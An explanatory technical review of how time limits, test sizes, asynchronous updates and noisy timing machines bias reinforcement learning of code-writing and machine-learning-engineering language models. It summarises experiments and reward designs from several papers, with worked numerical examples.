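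This result is surprising because any program that passes all the tests also passes the small ones, so a stricter reward might be expected to add fast solutions without losing any correct ones. Instead, many failures changed from one kind to the other on the same problem. In one comparison on 123 hard problems, 43.7% of the resource-limit failures of the model trained on the smallest tests became correctness failures in the model trained on all the tests.

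One of the paper's examples suggests why. The task is to find where up to 200,000 horizontal bars come to rest when they fall in a grid. The model trained on small tests made several mistakes, then submitted a direct simulation that moves one bar down one row at a time. All five of its programs passed. The model trained on all tests failed all five times. In the attempt reproduced in the paper, it tried a faster method using a segment tree, a data structure that answers questions about ranges quickly, but processed the bars in the wrong order. A simulation could need 40 billion moves at the largest permitted sizes, so the benchmark's own tests were presumably much easier than the problem allowed.

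A large number of tests does not by itself train a model to write fast programs. Zheng and colleagues also compared training on AlphaCode's dataset with training on a newer one that has fewer tests but a much wider range of input sizes. The model trained on AlphaCode's dataset failed by exceeding resource limits on 28.9% of attempts at hard problems, compared with 15.8% for the model trained on the newer one. AlphaCode's developers had already found, by checking manually, that their tests accepted many slow programs. The comparison indicates that training with such tests also leads a model to write more slow programs.

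Partial credit did not resolve the conflict. In one experiment, a program earned a sixth of the full reward for each of six size thresholds if it passed every test up to that size. This reward is the average of the six binary rewards, so it adds no information to them. The model trained this way had the same trade-off between slow and wrong programs as the others. A smoother version, based on the size of the first failed test, did slightly worse.

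Telling the model how its program had failed was more promising. Zheng and colleagues gave the model its failed program and statistics on whether the tests had ended in timeouts, exceptions or wrong answers, then asked it to try again. Training on these repairs raised the 32B model's overall solve rate without tools to 62.6%, compared with 61.2% when the model made the same number of extra attempts without the information. Its success rate at repairing failed programs on hard problems rose from 14.2% to 17.9%. Gains in the other settings were smaller and less consistent, so Zheng and colleagues regard the method as exploratory.

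They could also change the balance after training. They subtracted the loosely trained model's numerical weights from the strictly trained model's and added the difference to the strict model. On 141 problems that both the strict and the new model solved, the new model's programs were on average 1.14 times as fast. Going further in this direction again led to more wrong answers, and eventually to many responses the runner could not use.

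### What 100 times the limit revealed

A resource-limit failure could be a correct but slow program, or it could be a wrong program that the runner stopped before the error appeared. Zheng and colleagues reran these programs with 100 times the original time. Between 16% and 40% then passed every test, depending on the setting and the training threshold. These are the figures for models trained on all tests:

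| Result with 100 times the time | No tools | Python tool | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs rerun | 104 | 89 | 69 |
| Passed every test | 34.6% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| Wrong answer | 2.9% | 11.2% | 5.8% |
| Ran out of memory | 8.7% | 10.1% | 13.0% |
| Still ran out of time | 49.0% | 41.6% | 52.2% |
| Other | 4.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

For each program that remained unresolved, a language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, judged whether the method was correct but slow or contained an error. It answered several times, the majority answer was used, and disagreements were checked by hand. Together, the reruns and these judgements reclassified between 5% and 32% of the original resource-limit failures as correctness failures, which left the trade-off almost unchanged.

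The reruns are stronger evidence about how the training methods compare than about any single timeout. About half the programs still had no result after 100 times the limit, and their classification depends on a model's reading of the code. The groups were also small, at 69 to 167 programs each. The results do at least rule out treating every timeout as a correct program that needed slightly more time.

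### Memory exhaustion behind a timeout

Across all settings and thresholds, 5% to 14% of the programs that had timed out ran out of memory when given more time. The timeout label correctly identified the first limit they reached, but it didn't show that they also used too much memory. For example, a program that stores 100 megabytes of results a second has used one gigabyte when a ten-second limit stops it. With a two-gigabyte memory limit, it would have run out of memory ten seconds later.

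The HumanEval harness reports memory kills as timeouts. The kernel's counters can reveal these kills, but they would have shown none here because none had happened yet. Such programs typically built large tables or stored entire search trees.

The figure of 5% to 14% may be too low, because some of the programs still running at the end could have run out of memory later. It also depends on the memory limit, since a larger limit would have let some programs finish. Recording how much memory each program was using when it timed out would identify many suspicious cases without a rerun. A program at 95% of its memory limit after ten seconds is a poor candidate for a longer run, although its memory use might have stopped growing.

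The distinction matters if the model is told why it failed. A programmer advised to reduce the running time may store more intermediate results, which would make this kind of program worse.

### Tight limits and small tests

The time limit and the size of the tests can bias training in opposite directions. A tight limit favours fast programs, even where a slower correct one would be good enough. Removing large tests favours brute force, because a program that compares every pair of items still finishes in time on short lists.

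Removing large tests saves most of the running time, but it also removes the only tests that distinguish a fast method from a slow one. Suppose an exercise has 90 tests that take 10 milliseconds each and ten large tests that take two seconds each. The large tests account for 20 of the 20.9 seconds, so without them the runner could process more than 20 times as many programs.

A tighter time limit is a poor substitute for the missing tests. In the AlphaCode example, a program that compares every pair of letters took more than eight minutes for 100,000 letters but 8 milliseconds for 400. At the same speed, a program that looks at each letter once takes 10 milliseconds for 100,000 letters and 0.04 milliseconds for 400. With 100,000 letters, any limit between one second and eight minutes separates the two methods. With 400, the limit would have to be below 8 milliseconds. Starting Python can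 take longer than that, so the runner would reject programs for small delays unrelated to their method. A few large tests with a generous limit therefore distinguish between algorithms much better than many small tests with a tight one.

Zheng and colleagues found nearly equal solve rates at both ends of their range, so the choice depends on which failures the designer considers worse. For a script that will process a hundred records once, a slow correct program is clearly better than a fast wrong one. In a contest or on a busy server, a slow correct program may be as useless as a wrong one.

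### Running time, source code and response length

A preference for short running times is not a preference for short programs. The recursive Fibonacci function has only two lines but is hopelessly slow for `fib(100)`. This longer version returns the answer almost at once:

```python
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

Under a time limit, training would reward the five-line version and penalise the two-line one. For the falling bars, it would likewise reward a segment tree and penalise a simulation, even though the segment tree takes more code.

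The experiments by Zheng and colleagues are good evidence that stricter tests reduce the number of slow programs, but they did not measure whether the source code became shorter. A language model compared pairs of programs where the adjusted model's version was noticeably faster. It attributed 47.9% of the improvements to better algorithms or data structures and 32.7% to faster input and output or similar savings, and either kind of change can lengthen a program.

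The "length bias" reported in GRPO is a separate issue involving the length of the model's whole response, including its reasoning and, for an agent, the commands it issued. The original method divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. A correct response of 1,000 tokens therefore gets four times as much reinforcement per token as a correct one of 4,000 with the same advantage. For wrong responses, the penalty per token shrinks with length. As *SWE-Master* explains, this favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones. Both *SWE-Master* and DeepSWE divide by a fixed number instead.

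Even after this correction, a limit on the whole run can push the model toward shorter responses. The 20-minute limit in DeepSWE and the 90-minute limit in *SWE-Master* include the time the model spends writing, so a long chain of reasoning can cause a timeout even if the final program runs in a millisecond. This pressure does not always dominate, though. In *SWE-Master*, the number of turns gradually rose during training, although a correct run that reached a limit received only half the reward.

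## Asynchronous training and the pull toward quick programs, 2015 to 2026

Quick programs can gain influence over training even when no program reaches a limit. A synchronous system updates the model only after the slowest run finishes, so a program that takes a minute counts as much as one that takes a second. *Asynchronous training* updates the model with whichever runs have finished. This keeps the processors busy, but the results of quick programs arrive first, and the model may have changed by the time the slow ones finish.

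### Two valleys in a simulated search

Evolutionary algorithms had this problem before language models did. An asynchronous evolutionary algorithm creates a new candidate from the current population whenever a processor becomes free. A quick candidate can finish, enter the population and have many generations of descendants while a slow one is still running. Researchers call the resulting preference for quick candidates *evaluation-time bias*.

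Scott and De Jong (2015) began a series of studies of asynchronous evolutionary algorithms with *Understanding Simple Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms*. In one test, each candidate was a number that set its own evaluation time, and all candidates had the same fitness. A drift towards small numbers would have shown a preference for speed itself, but they found none. This is probably because every evaluation that starts also finishes. Quick candidates finish sooner, but in the long run each kind enters the population as often as the algorithm creates it. *Repopulation Frequency as a Driving Factor in Bias Correction* (2026) describes quick candidates as becoming parents more often regardless of fitness, which is a stronger claim than this test supports.

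Scott and De Jong did find a bias when fitness and evaluation time both varied. Karns and Desell (2025), in *Evaluation Time Bias in Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms*, rebuilt that experiment from its published description. Each candidate was a position in a landscape with two valleys, and the goal was to find the lowest point. In the replication, both valleys were at first 10 units deep. In one setting, an evaluation took almost no time at the bottom of one valley, 10 time units on the surrounding plain and 20 at the bottom of the other. The population had ten members, and ten simulated processors evaluated 1,000 candidates.

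Scott and De Jong ran each setting 5,000 times, and Karns and Desell ran each a million times. When the two valleys were equally deep and evaluation time was constant, the search was equally likely to end in either. If one valley was quicker to evaluate, the search ended there more often. When the depths differed, the search was more likely to miss the deeper valley if the shallower one was quicker to evaluate. Karns and Desell largely confirmed these findings but could not reproduce one of the four original figures.

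They also found that the bias toward quick candidates depends heavily on how the search begins. The algorithm fills its first population with the first ten random candidates to finish, so quick ones may be overrepresented before selection begins. Crossover made the bias worse. Starting with a more varied population reduced it about as much as changing how the algorithm selects parents. *The Impact of Asynchrony on Parallel Model-Based EAs* (2023) notes that the bias also depends on the number of processors and the distribution of evaluation times.

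One of those remedies counts how often each candidate has produced offspring and selects the parents with the lowest counts. In the tests reported in *A Frequency-based Parent Selection for Reducing the Effect of Evaluation Time Bias* (2021), this reduced the bias towards regions that are quick to evaluate and kept the search asynchronous.

In *Avoiding Excess Computation in Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms*, Scott, Coletti and colleagues instead let candidates reproduce while they were still running. They simulated a population of 50 in which one candidate was better than the others but took 100 times as long to evaluate. The slow evaluation delayed the takeover by its descendants but never prevented it, because they won every comparison with a worse candidate. Early reproduction shortened the median takeover time from 621.5 to 505.5 units. The method made no significant difference on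 a more realistic problem, steering a simulated racing car.

The bias toward quick programs can also be useful. *Asynchronous Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (Martin et al., 2015) used it to favour the more efficient of two equally good solutions. Unlike a step budget, the bias discourages useless code even in programs that finish far below the limit.

### Long episodes cut short

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied evolution strategies to reinforcement learning. This method creates many slightly altered copies of a model, runs each one through an episode (a complete attempt at a task such as a game), and then moves the model towards the copies that scored well. Workers that finished early sat idle until the longest episodes ended, so they limited the number of steps per episode and adjusted this limit during training. According to *A Scalable Finite Difference Method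 for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Raisbeck and Lee, 2022), this guaranteed that the workers were busy at least half the time.

When workers must wait for the slowest episode to finish, a limit of twice the average episode length keeps them busy at least half the time. Suppose four workers run one episode each, and three episodes last 100 steps while the fourth would last 900. With a limit of 300, the fourth stops early and the average length is 150, half the limit. The workers are then busy for 600 of the 1,200 steps available to them.

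The method underrates long episodes. If a simulated robot earns one point for every step it stays upright, the best copy scores 300 instead of 900. If the only reward comes on reaching a goal at step 900, that copy scores 0 and counts as a failure in training. Allen and colleagues criticise the method for artificially favouring short episodes, since only those provide complete information.

Allen and colleagues let every episode finish and use late results in a later update. Suppose a model's only parameter was 2.0 when a worker tested 2.1, and has since moved to 2.3. The result still shows how well 2.1 works, so their method treats it as a test of changing the current value by −0.2. This avoids both idle time and discarded episodes, but late results tend to lie in the direction of the model's earlier values, which introduces a different bias. They concluded that theory alone could not determine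 whether this tradeoff was worthwhile in general.

### Logistic regression in under a second

This bias is especially likely to affect programs that train other models, because they can take anything from a second to several days to run. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to write such programs. The tasks came from MLE-Bench, a collection of data-science competitions from the website Kaggle.

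In one competition, the program has to predict which requests on an internet forum resulted in a free pizza. The score measures how well it ranks the requests, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Under ordinary asynchronous training, the average running time of the model's programs fell sharply, and the model settled on logistic regression, a simple linear method that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64. With the paper's changes to training, the model wrote one program that used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. That program scored 0.66 and took 115 seconds.

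Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the drift. Slow programs time out more often, and asynchronous training collects fewer results from them. For the second reason, they estimate the number of samples of a kind of program *x* in a total time *T* as

*n*ₓ ≈ π(*x*) × *T* / Δ*t*ₓ

where π(*x*) is the probability that the model chooses this kind of program and Δ*t*ₓ is its running time. Quick programs therefore contribute more samples to the update. The remedy is to multiply each sample's contribution by its running time, which cancels the division. In practice, Yang and colleagues also divide by the average running time in the batch, so that the updates do not become too large.

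### Ten seconds against a thousand

Suppose the model chooses programs that run for 10 seconds and programs that run for 1,000 seconds equally often. In 100,000 seconds, the formula gives 5,000 quick runs and 50 slow ones, a ratio of 100 to 1. Each kind would take 50,000 seconds in total, so the formula describes a worker that divides its *time* equally between them.

A worker that draws a new program each time it finishes one divides its choices equally between the two kinds instead. The average run takes 505 seconds, so the worker completes about 198 runs in 100,000 seconds, or 99 of each kind. The number of samples is π(*x*) × *T* divided by the average duration of all runs, and this divisor is the same for both kinds. If every run finishes and every result counts, the long-run counts are equal, much as in Scott and De Jong's test with equal fitness.

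The order in which results arrive can still favor quick programs. If 128 workers start together, about 64 quick runs finish in the first 10 seconds and about 32 more in the next 10. After 100 seconds, nearly 128 quick runs have finished and almost every worker is busy with a slow program. The first slow result arrives after 1,000 seconds. By then, a system that updates after every 64 results would have made one or two updates from quick programs alone. If these updates made quick programs more likely, the workers would start fewer slow ones afterward.

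Early in training, such a head start can easily outweigh a small difference in quality. Yang and colleagues give a program that fails completely a reward of −10. Suppose half the programs fail this way, a quarter are quick and score 0.64, and a quarter are slow and score 0.66. The average reward is −4.675, so a quick working program has an advantage of +5.315 and a slow one +5.335. Each slow sample is reinforced only 0.4% more, which is negligible if the first updates contain several times as many quick samples.

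Cut-offs and discarded results can make the pull toward quick programs permanent. With a 600-second limit, every 1,000-second program would fail. Yang and colleagues' algorithm starts more runs than it needs and updates the model once a full batch has finished. The published description does not specify what happens to the remaining runs. If the system discards them, slow programs may never affect training, however good they are.

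The effect of duration weighting therefore depends on which results reach the update. The next table assumes that the model chooses both kinds equally often and gives the total weight of all slow runs relative to all quick ones:

| Situation | Quick runs : slow runs | Without weighting | With weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time for each kind, as in the formula | 100 : 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| New draw after each run, all results used | 1 : 1 | 1 | 100 |
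| 192 runs start, first 128 used | 96 : 32 | 0.33 | 33 |
| 256 runs start, first 128 used | 128 : 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting by duration restores the balance only in the first case. With equal counts, it creates an imbalance by giving each slow run 100 times the influence of a quick one. When the batch contains no slow runs, weighting cannot make up for their absence. In the third case, a factor of 3 would have been enough to compensate for the missing runs.

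A larger weight can also make slow programs less likely, because it multiplies negative advantages as well as positive ones. Training very strongly discourages a program that runs for 1,000 seconds and then fails. But a script that crashes after a tenth of a second has only a hundredth of the weight of one that fails after ten seconds, so training discourages it much less.

A simpler remedy would be to keep every late result and, when updating, correct for changes in the model since the run began. If some results are missing, the system could weight each kind of program by the inverse of its chance of being included. Both approaches require a record of every run that started, including those that never finished.

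### Results on twelve tasks

Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the 3B model on each of 12 competitions, for one to three days on eight graphics processors. They chose competitions where the untrained model could already produce a valid answer. They graded 128 programs from each trained model and reported the best score. On 8 of the 12 tasks, that score beat those of much larger models that wrote and revised programs without further training. The average improvement was 22% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% over GPT-4o, two models from 2024.

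The results varied widely between tasks. On leaf classification, where lower scores are better, the small model scored 0.124 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.436. On matching phrases from patents, where higher scores are better, the small model scored 0.527 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.805.

These figures do not show how much duration weighting helped, because the training included several other changes. A separate copy of the original model added progress messages to each program so the system could give partial credit. Half the prompts were also requests to improve an earlier program instead of starting from scratch.

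Yang and colleagues tested the weighting by itself by comparing running times during training with and without it. With weighting, the model found slower and better methods such as gradient boosting, which builds many decision trees one after another, whereas without it the model soon settled on logistic regression. This supports the claim that weighting counters the drift toward quick programs, but the comparison does not include scores for the 12 tasks. Average running times still tended to fall with weighting, perhaps partly because the model learned to write more efficient code.

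The improvement prompts were tested separately on all 12 tasks. They raised the final result on 10 of them, and the average gain across all 12 was 8%. On the pizza task, the score was 0.643 without the prompts and 0.663 with them. Both versions probably used duration weighting. If so, duration weighting without the prompts scored almost the same as the original logistic regression, and much of the gain on this task may have come from the prompts.

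### Charging for time

A year later, Sherry Yang co-wrote a paper with nearly the opposite aim. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, deliberately charge each program for the time it uses. Training uses the relative reward

*r̃* = *r* − *ρ̂* × *δ*

where *r* is the program's ordinary reward, *δ* is its running time and *ρ̂* is an estimate of how much reward the model could earn per unit of time. A program has a positive relative reward only if it earns more than the same time would be expected to earn elsewhere.

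The right charge depends on the best available programs, and which programs are best depends on the charge. Tian and Yang show that one can start with a guess and improve it. The four options in this example come from one of their simulations, with time in arbitrary units:

| Option | Reward | Time | Reward per unit of time | *r̃* at *ρ̂* = 0 | *r̃* at *ρ̂* = 0.3 | *r̃* at *ρ̂* = 0.475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
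| A | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.300 | **0.90** | 0 | −0.525 |
| B | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.475 | 0.57 | **0.21** | 0 |
| C | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.20 | **0.025** |
| D | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.350 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.075 |

With no charge for time, option A has the highest relative reward. A earns 0.3 per unit of time, so the next charge is 0.3, and at that charge option B is best. B earns 0.475 per unit, and at a charge of 0.475 option C is best. C earns 0.5 per unit and is still best at a charge of 0.5, so the process stops. In 30 units of time, repeating C earns 15 points and repeating A earns 9, although a single run of A earns more than a single run of any other option. Repeating D, the quickest option, would earn 10.5.

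The rate can't be calculated exactly because a language model can write too many different programs, so Tian and Yang estimate it from earlier results. They fit a statistical distribution to past rewards and running times, draw 1,000 possible rates from it, and use the 95th percentile as a deliberately high estimate. Because the method uses measured running times, a busy machine can also increase a program's penalty.

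### How failed runs pay

A time penalty can make a quick crash score higher than a valid program. Suppose a program loses 0.001 points per second and a failed script scores 0 before the penalty. Failing sooner would then always score higher than failing later. A valid program that scores 0.4 after 500 seconds gets 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, while a script that crashes after 0.1 seconds gets −0.0001, so training would favor crashing.

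Tian and Yang therefore give every failure a reward of −10 and subtract the time penalty for the full limit, however soon the failure happened. With a limit of 600 seconds, each failure in this example gets −10 − 0.6 = −10.6, so an immediate crash and an endless loop receive the same penalty, and both rank below any valid program. The drawback is that the reward drops steeply at the limit. A program that scores 0.66 after 599 seconds gets 0.061, while one that needs 601 seconds gets −10.6.

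In a second set of experiments, they made an exception for unfinished work. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model, and the runner stopped each attempt after 1,500 seconds. A stopped run that had already printed measurements of the model's quality counted as valid and received credit for the quality it had reached. *SWE-Master* similarly gives half credit for unsubmitted patches.

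### Gains under a fixed time budget

Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B with a penalty for running time on 22 MLE-Bench tasks, most of which had a limit of 600 seconds per program. They also trained the same model with the same limit but no penalty. Both versions repeatedly improved their own earlier programs, and Tian and Yang compared their average scores after equal amounts of running time. The penalty improved the result by an average of 19.2% across 20 tasks, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements.

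A faster program can also be better. In one task, the program has to identify the author of a passage from a horror story, and a lower score is better. The comparison model wrote a program with 1,200 decision trees that ran for 13 seconds and scored 0.727. The model whose training accounted for running time wrote a program that used word counts and logistic regression, ran for 5 seconds and scored 0.469.

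The goal of the speed task is to bring the prediction error of a small language model, a version of NanoGPT, down to 3.28 as quickly as possible. At the final time budget, the new method's margin below 3.28 was 85.7% larger than the comparison method's. The percentage is large because it refers only to that margin. If the comparison method had reached 3.270, for example, the new method would have reached about 3.261. The comparison method also included running time in its reward, so this experiment compared two ways of penalizing running time.

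### The best final result or the most per hour

In the pizza task, maximising the score and maximising reward per second favour different programs. Yang and colleagues treated settling on the one-second logistic regression as a failure of training, because a random forest that took 115 seconds scored 0.66, which was 0.02 higher. Measured by reward per second, the logistic regression is more than 100 times as good. If the aim is a single model for the competition, the random forest is better, and the extra two minutes hardly matter. In that case, training should correct for missing slow runs but not penalise running time itself.

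Reward per hour is the right measure when the results of many runs add up. In an hour, one processor could train about 31 of the random forests or at least 3,600 of the logistic regressions. The quick method is much more useful if thousands of customers each need their own model, but if there is only one task, repeating the same logistic regression 3,600 times achieves no more than running it once. Penalizing run time also makes sense in the NanoGPT task, where speed is part of the goal.

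The reward rate also depends on which score counts as zero. On the pizza task, a script that gives every request the same probability scores 0.5 without learning anything. If it takes 0.2 seconds, its reward rate is 2.5 points per second, compared with about 0.7 for a logistic regression that scores 0.64 in 0.9 seconds. Subtracting 0.5 from every score reverses the order, because the script then gets no reward. Tian and Yang use unadjusted scores like these as rewards on 15 of their tasks. Their improved average scores suggest that training did not generally end in trivial programs, but a different zero point could have changed the balance between speed and quality.

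Many projects fall between these aims, for example when an agent has one hour to find the best program. A quick program leaves time for more attempts, but only the best attempt counts. A designer can then set a time penalty directly instead of estimating a reward rate. On the pizza task, the random forest scores 0.02 points higher but takes about 114 seconds longer, so it is preferable if the penalty is below about 0.00018 points per second, or 0.63 points per hour.

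## How much of a timeout or memory kill is due to the machine, 2026

Running time depends on the machine as well as the program, so a penalty for it does too. Zheng and colleagues reran slow programs with 100 times the limit to find out whether the programs were correct, not whether they would have passed under the original limit on a less loaded machine. A *false timeout* occurs when a correct program times out but would have finished on a less loaded machine or under a reasonable limit.

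### From a good run to a failure

Pierre Chambon and colleagues at Meta and Inria studied this problem because they wanted to reward a model for fast programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* describes a measured running time as

measured time = true time × (1 + proportional error) + fixed delay

A slower processor, or another program using the same memory, lengthens a run in proportion to its usual duration. Waiting for the system to start a process adds roughly the same delay to every run. Suppose runs take 20% longer than usual, plus a delay of 50 milliseconds. A program that normally needs 8 seconds then takes 9.65 and still meets a ten-second limit, but one that needs 8.5 takes 10.25 and fails. A program that needs 0.07 seconds takes 0.134, almost twice as long, which meets a ten-second limit but exceeds a limit of 0.1 seconds.

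A program that gets too little processor time only slows down, but one that briefly needs too much memory may be killed. Suppose a program has four helpers that normally hold 200 megabytes each and briefly need 350 while they sort their data. If they sort one after another, total memory use peaks at 950 megabytes. If a slow disk delays the first helper and all four sort at once, the same program with the same input reaches 1.4 gigabytes, and a one-gigabyte limit ends the run.

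Rare faults add up over many tests. If one execution in 1,000 fails for a reason unrelated to the program, a correct program has a 3.0% chance of losing its binary reward with 30 tests and a 13.9% chance with 150.

### A range of 41 points for unchanged programs

Chambon and colleagues first used a runner on the same machines that trained the model, which was adequate for checking answers. To see whether it could also measure speed, they ran unchanged programs repeatedly and compared each one's times with a fixed list of times from human solutions. They ranked the program on every test from 0% (faster than all the human solutions) to 100% (slower than all of them), then averaged the ranks.

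Over 425 reruns on 23 problems, the gap between a program's best and worst average rank averaged 41.2 percentage points, so a program could appear in the fastest 30% in one run and the slowest 30% in another. The largest gap was 73.7 points. The fixed human times probably explain part of this variation, because a slowdown on the machine delayed only the program under test, whereas it would also have delayed the human solutions if they had been run at the same time.

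They made these measurements outside the training loop, so the machines were not even doing their usual work. In a separate test, they ran 724 jobs while other programs kept the processors busy:

| Added load, as a share of the machine's processor capacity | Jobs that did not complete | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 294 | 41% |
| 50% | 485 | 67% |
| 100% | 531 | 73% |
| 200% | 613 | 85% |

In the first row, two in five jobs failed without any load, so load was not the only problem. The failures included memory exhaustion, general instability and very slow runs. But the jobs were the same in every row, so the other 319 failures at the highest load came from the machine's condition.

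Unreliable timing can also reverse a comparison between models. With a limit of 0.1 seconds on the local runner, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.1% and a version trained for speed scored 11.2%. On a more stable system, the speed-trained version scored higher, although both solved under 1% of problems at that limit.

Chambon and colleagues used 36,660 pairs of measurements to try to convert the local times into times from the more stable system. None of the four formulas they tried predicted the times for a new problem better than a plain average. Multiplying by a constant would have worked if the local machines had simply been faster.

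When training used the local runner, the run with only the ordinary correctness tests finished. All seven runs with larger tests failed after 160 to 1,620 of the planned 5,000 updates, even though the scheduler restarted each of them five times. The generated programs used memory on machines that already held the model and its training data, so the kernel killed processes there, which ended the training program itself.

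### An isolated service and its own failures

Chambon and colleagues therefore moved execution to a separate group of machines, where each test runs with its own processor cores, one gigabyte of memory and a hard limit of ten seconds. Repeated measurements then varied much less. The standard deviation of a program's average rank was 2.1 points, compared with 11.0 on the local runner. The two figures come from different sets of problems, but the gap is too large for that to be the only cause.

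A remote service can fail in ways that a local runner cannot, for example by returning no usable result. The system then retries the request, and if that fails, it may run the test locally. On a correctness test, it accepts the local verdict and ignores the time. On a speed test, it records a local success as a ten-second timeout, because times from the two machines are not comparable. This false timeout lowers the program's speed rank but does not make the program count as wrong.

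Such failures were rare on average and came in bursts. Thirteen training runs of 10,000 updates had four bursts after the first 1,000 updates. In the worst burst, the share of programs that the service handled without local help fell from about 98% to 54% within 20 updates, and timeouts rose to 14.1%. The average reward dropped to 0.02, compared with 0.34 over the whole run. At the worst moment, the service reported no outright infrastructure errors. It still returned results, but many were inconclusive. An operator watching only the error count would have missed the problem while the model learned from hundreds of distorted results.

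### Correcting old measurements

The human times raised a further difficulty. Chambon and colleagues had measured them once and stored them, and the service had since changed. They reran the human solutions to 33 problems about 20 times each and compared the new times with the old ones. This formula described the change well:

new time = 0.6306 × old time + 0.0529 seconds

A stored time of 5 seconds becomes 3.21 seconds and a stored time of 1 second becomes 0.68, so long runs had become faster. But a stored time of 0.1 seconds becomes 0.116, because the fixed delay outweighs the gain in speed. The two effects cancel out at about 0.14 seconds. A single multiplier can't describe both changes, and correcting with one made the rankings worse than leaving the times uncorrected.

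The correction raised the correlation between the ranking from stored times and a fresh ranking from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a second round of measurements, the multiplier was almost unchanged at 0.6243, but the fixed delay had fallen from 53 to 38 milliseconds.

A difference of 15 milliseconds can greatly change a model's score when the standard is strict. In one check, Chambon and colleagues kept a model's programs and their running times unchanged and reduced the fixed part of the human times by about that much. The share of problems on which the model was both correct and among the fastest 10% fell from 38.8% to 1.2%. The order of the models hardly changed, so it was much more reliable than any of the scores. Using slightly different corrections during training also made little difference, perhaps because an error that affects every program for an exercise largely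 cancels out when GRPO compares them.

Counting instructions, as early program-search systems did, would have avoided much of this trouble, but it would not have measured how long a user waits.

### Larger tests

Better machines alone would not have made the timings reliable, because the tests were too short. Chambon and colleagues started from AlphaCode's dataset, where correct human programs in Python took 0.088 seconds per test on average. A 50-millisecond delay would add more than half to that time, but only 5% to a one-second run.

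To create longer tests, a language model wrote ten input generators per problem, and each generator supplied 15 candidate tests. Tests were kept only if the human solutions agreed on the output. The new speed tests took 0.334 seconds on average, and 6.9% of them took more than a second, compared with 0.4% of the original tests.

A program can also time out because the test is too large. On one problem, 15 of 17 human solutions known to be correct timed out on the first set of generated tests. Chambon and colleagues removed correctness tests on which many correct solutions timed out, but tolerated some timeouts on the speed tests because they help separate slow programs from fast ones.

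They then kept only problems whose test times varied enough that the middle half spanned at least 30% of the median. Of the 2,723 problems that had passed the earlier checks, 1,302 met this condition. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 of these, rewarding it according to its programs' speed rank, and it solved 16.1% of test problems with a program that was correct and among the fastest 30%. When they trained it on 1,000 problems that failed the condition, it did so for 9.1%. If all tests take about the same short time, a ranking by speed mostly reflects chance delays.

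Noise can make a problem appear to have enough variation. On the local runner, 81% of problems seemed to have enough, compared with only 48% on the isolated service.

### Rewarding speed without losing correctness

With better tests and steadier machines, the simplest reward is to give correct programs more credit the faster they run. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* states that this increased the share of solutions in the faster half of the human ranking by 15%, while the share of correct solutions fell by 2% to 4%. The detailed results show that the cost depends on the comparison. The table gives the share of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved with a single program after 10,000 updates:

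| Reward during training | Correct | Correct and in the faster half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness on the original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Correctness on the original and added tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Correctness, with more credit for a shorter average time | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Fixed limit of 2 seconds on the speed tests | 46.6% | 22.1% | 10.6% |
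| Fixed limit of 0.5 seconds on the speed tests | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% |
| Correct and, on average, in the fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

The simple speed reward lowered correctness by 8% and increased the share in the faster half by only 5% compared with the second row, which used the same added tests. Much of its apparent benefit over ordinary training therefore came from the added tests.

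The reward in the last row worked much better. Only correct programs whose average rank was in the fastest 30% earned the full reward, and all others received the lowest. Compared with ordinary training in the first row, this more than doubled the share of problems in the last column without reducing correctness. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 13.7% to 30.9% on the same measure, and its correctness stayed at about 70%.

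The reward must not treat speed as a substitute for correctness. When Chambon and colleagues added points for speed to points for correctness, fast wrong programs earned some reward, and the 7-billion-parameter model's correctness fell to between 36% and 42%. When they rewarded only speed, the model ended up solving no problems.

These gains do not fully remove the conflict between speed and correctness that Zheng and colleagues found. On LiveCodeBench, which the training had not targeted, the best speed reward lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's correctness from 56.4% to 53.9% overall and from 29.8% to 25.8% on hard problems. Chambon and colleagues point out that this evaluation had no effective time limit, so fast programs gained nothing. With ten attempts per problem, the overall difference nearly disappeared (66.3% and 65.6%). Even so, a user who needs one correct answer to a hard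 problem and doesn't mind waiting would be slightly better off with the ordinary model.

### Time limits that leave nothing to learn

With the 2-second limit in the table, almost every correct program passes, and the results resemble training without a speed reward. The 0.5-second limit separates fast programs from slow ones. A 0.1-second limit, which Chambon and colleagues describe as degenerate, would make ordinary correct programs time out on about half of the tests, because the median time of correct human programs on these tests is 0.099 seconds.

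They also tried a separate limit for each test, set from the human times on that test. This is fairer in principle than one limit for all tests, but a small delay can make a fast program fail a short test. If the human times range from 95 to 105 milliseconds and the limit is 98, a delay of ten milliseconds fails a program that would otherwise have been the fastest. A program has to meet many such limits, so it has many chances to fail this way.

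When rewards become very rare, many GRPO groups contain no successful program, so the model learns nothing from them. If each program independently has a 20% chance of success, 3% of groups of 16 will have no successes. This rises to 44% of groups at a 5% chance and 85% at a 1% chance. The processors do the same work in every case, even when most of the results are useless for training.

With the separate limits, so many groups had identical rewards that Chambon and colleagues stopped the three runs after 5,000 updates. By then, the models solved 31% to 36% of problems correctly, compared with 41% to 43% for two other methods at the same point. Loosening the limit from the fastest 30% of human times to the fastest 80% helped only a little.

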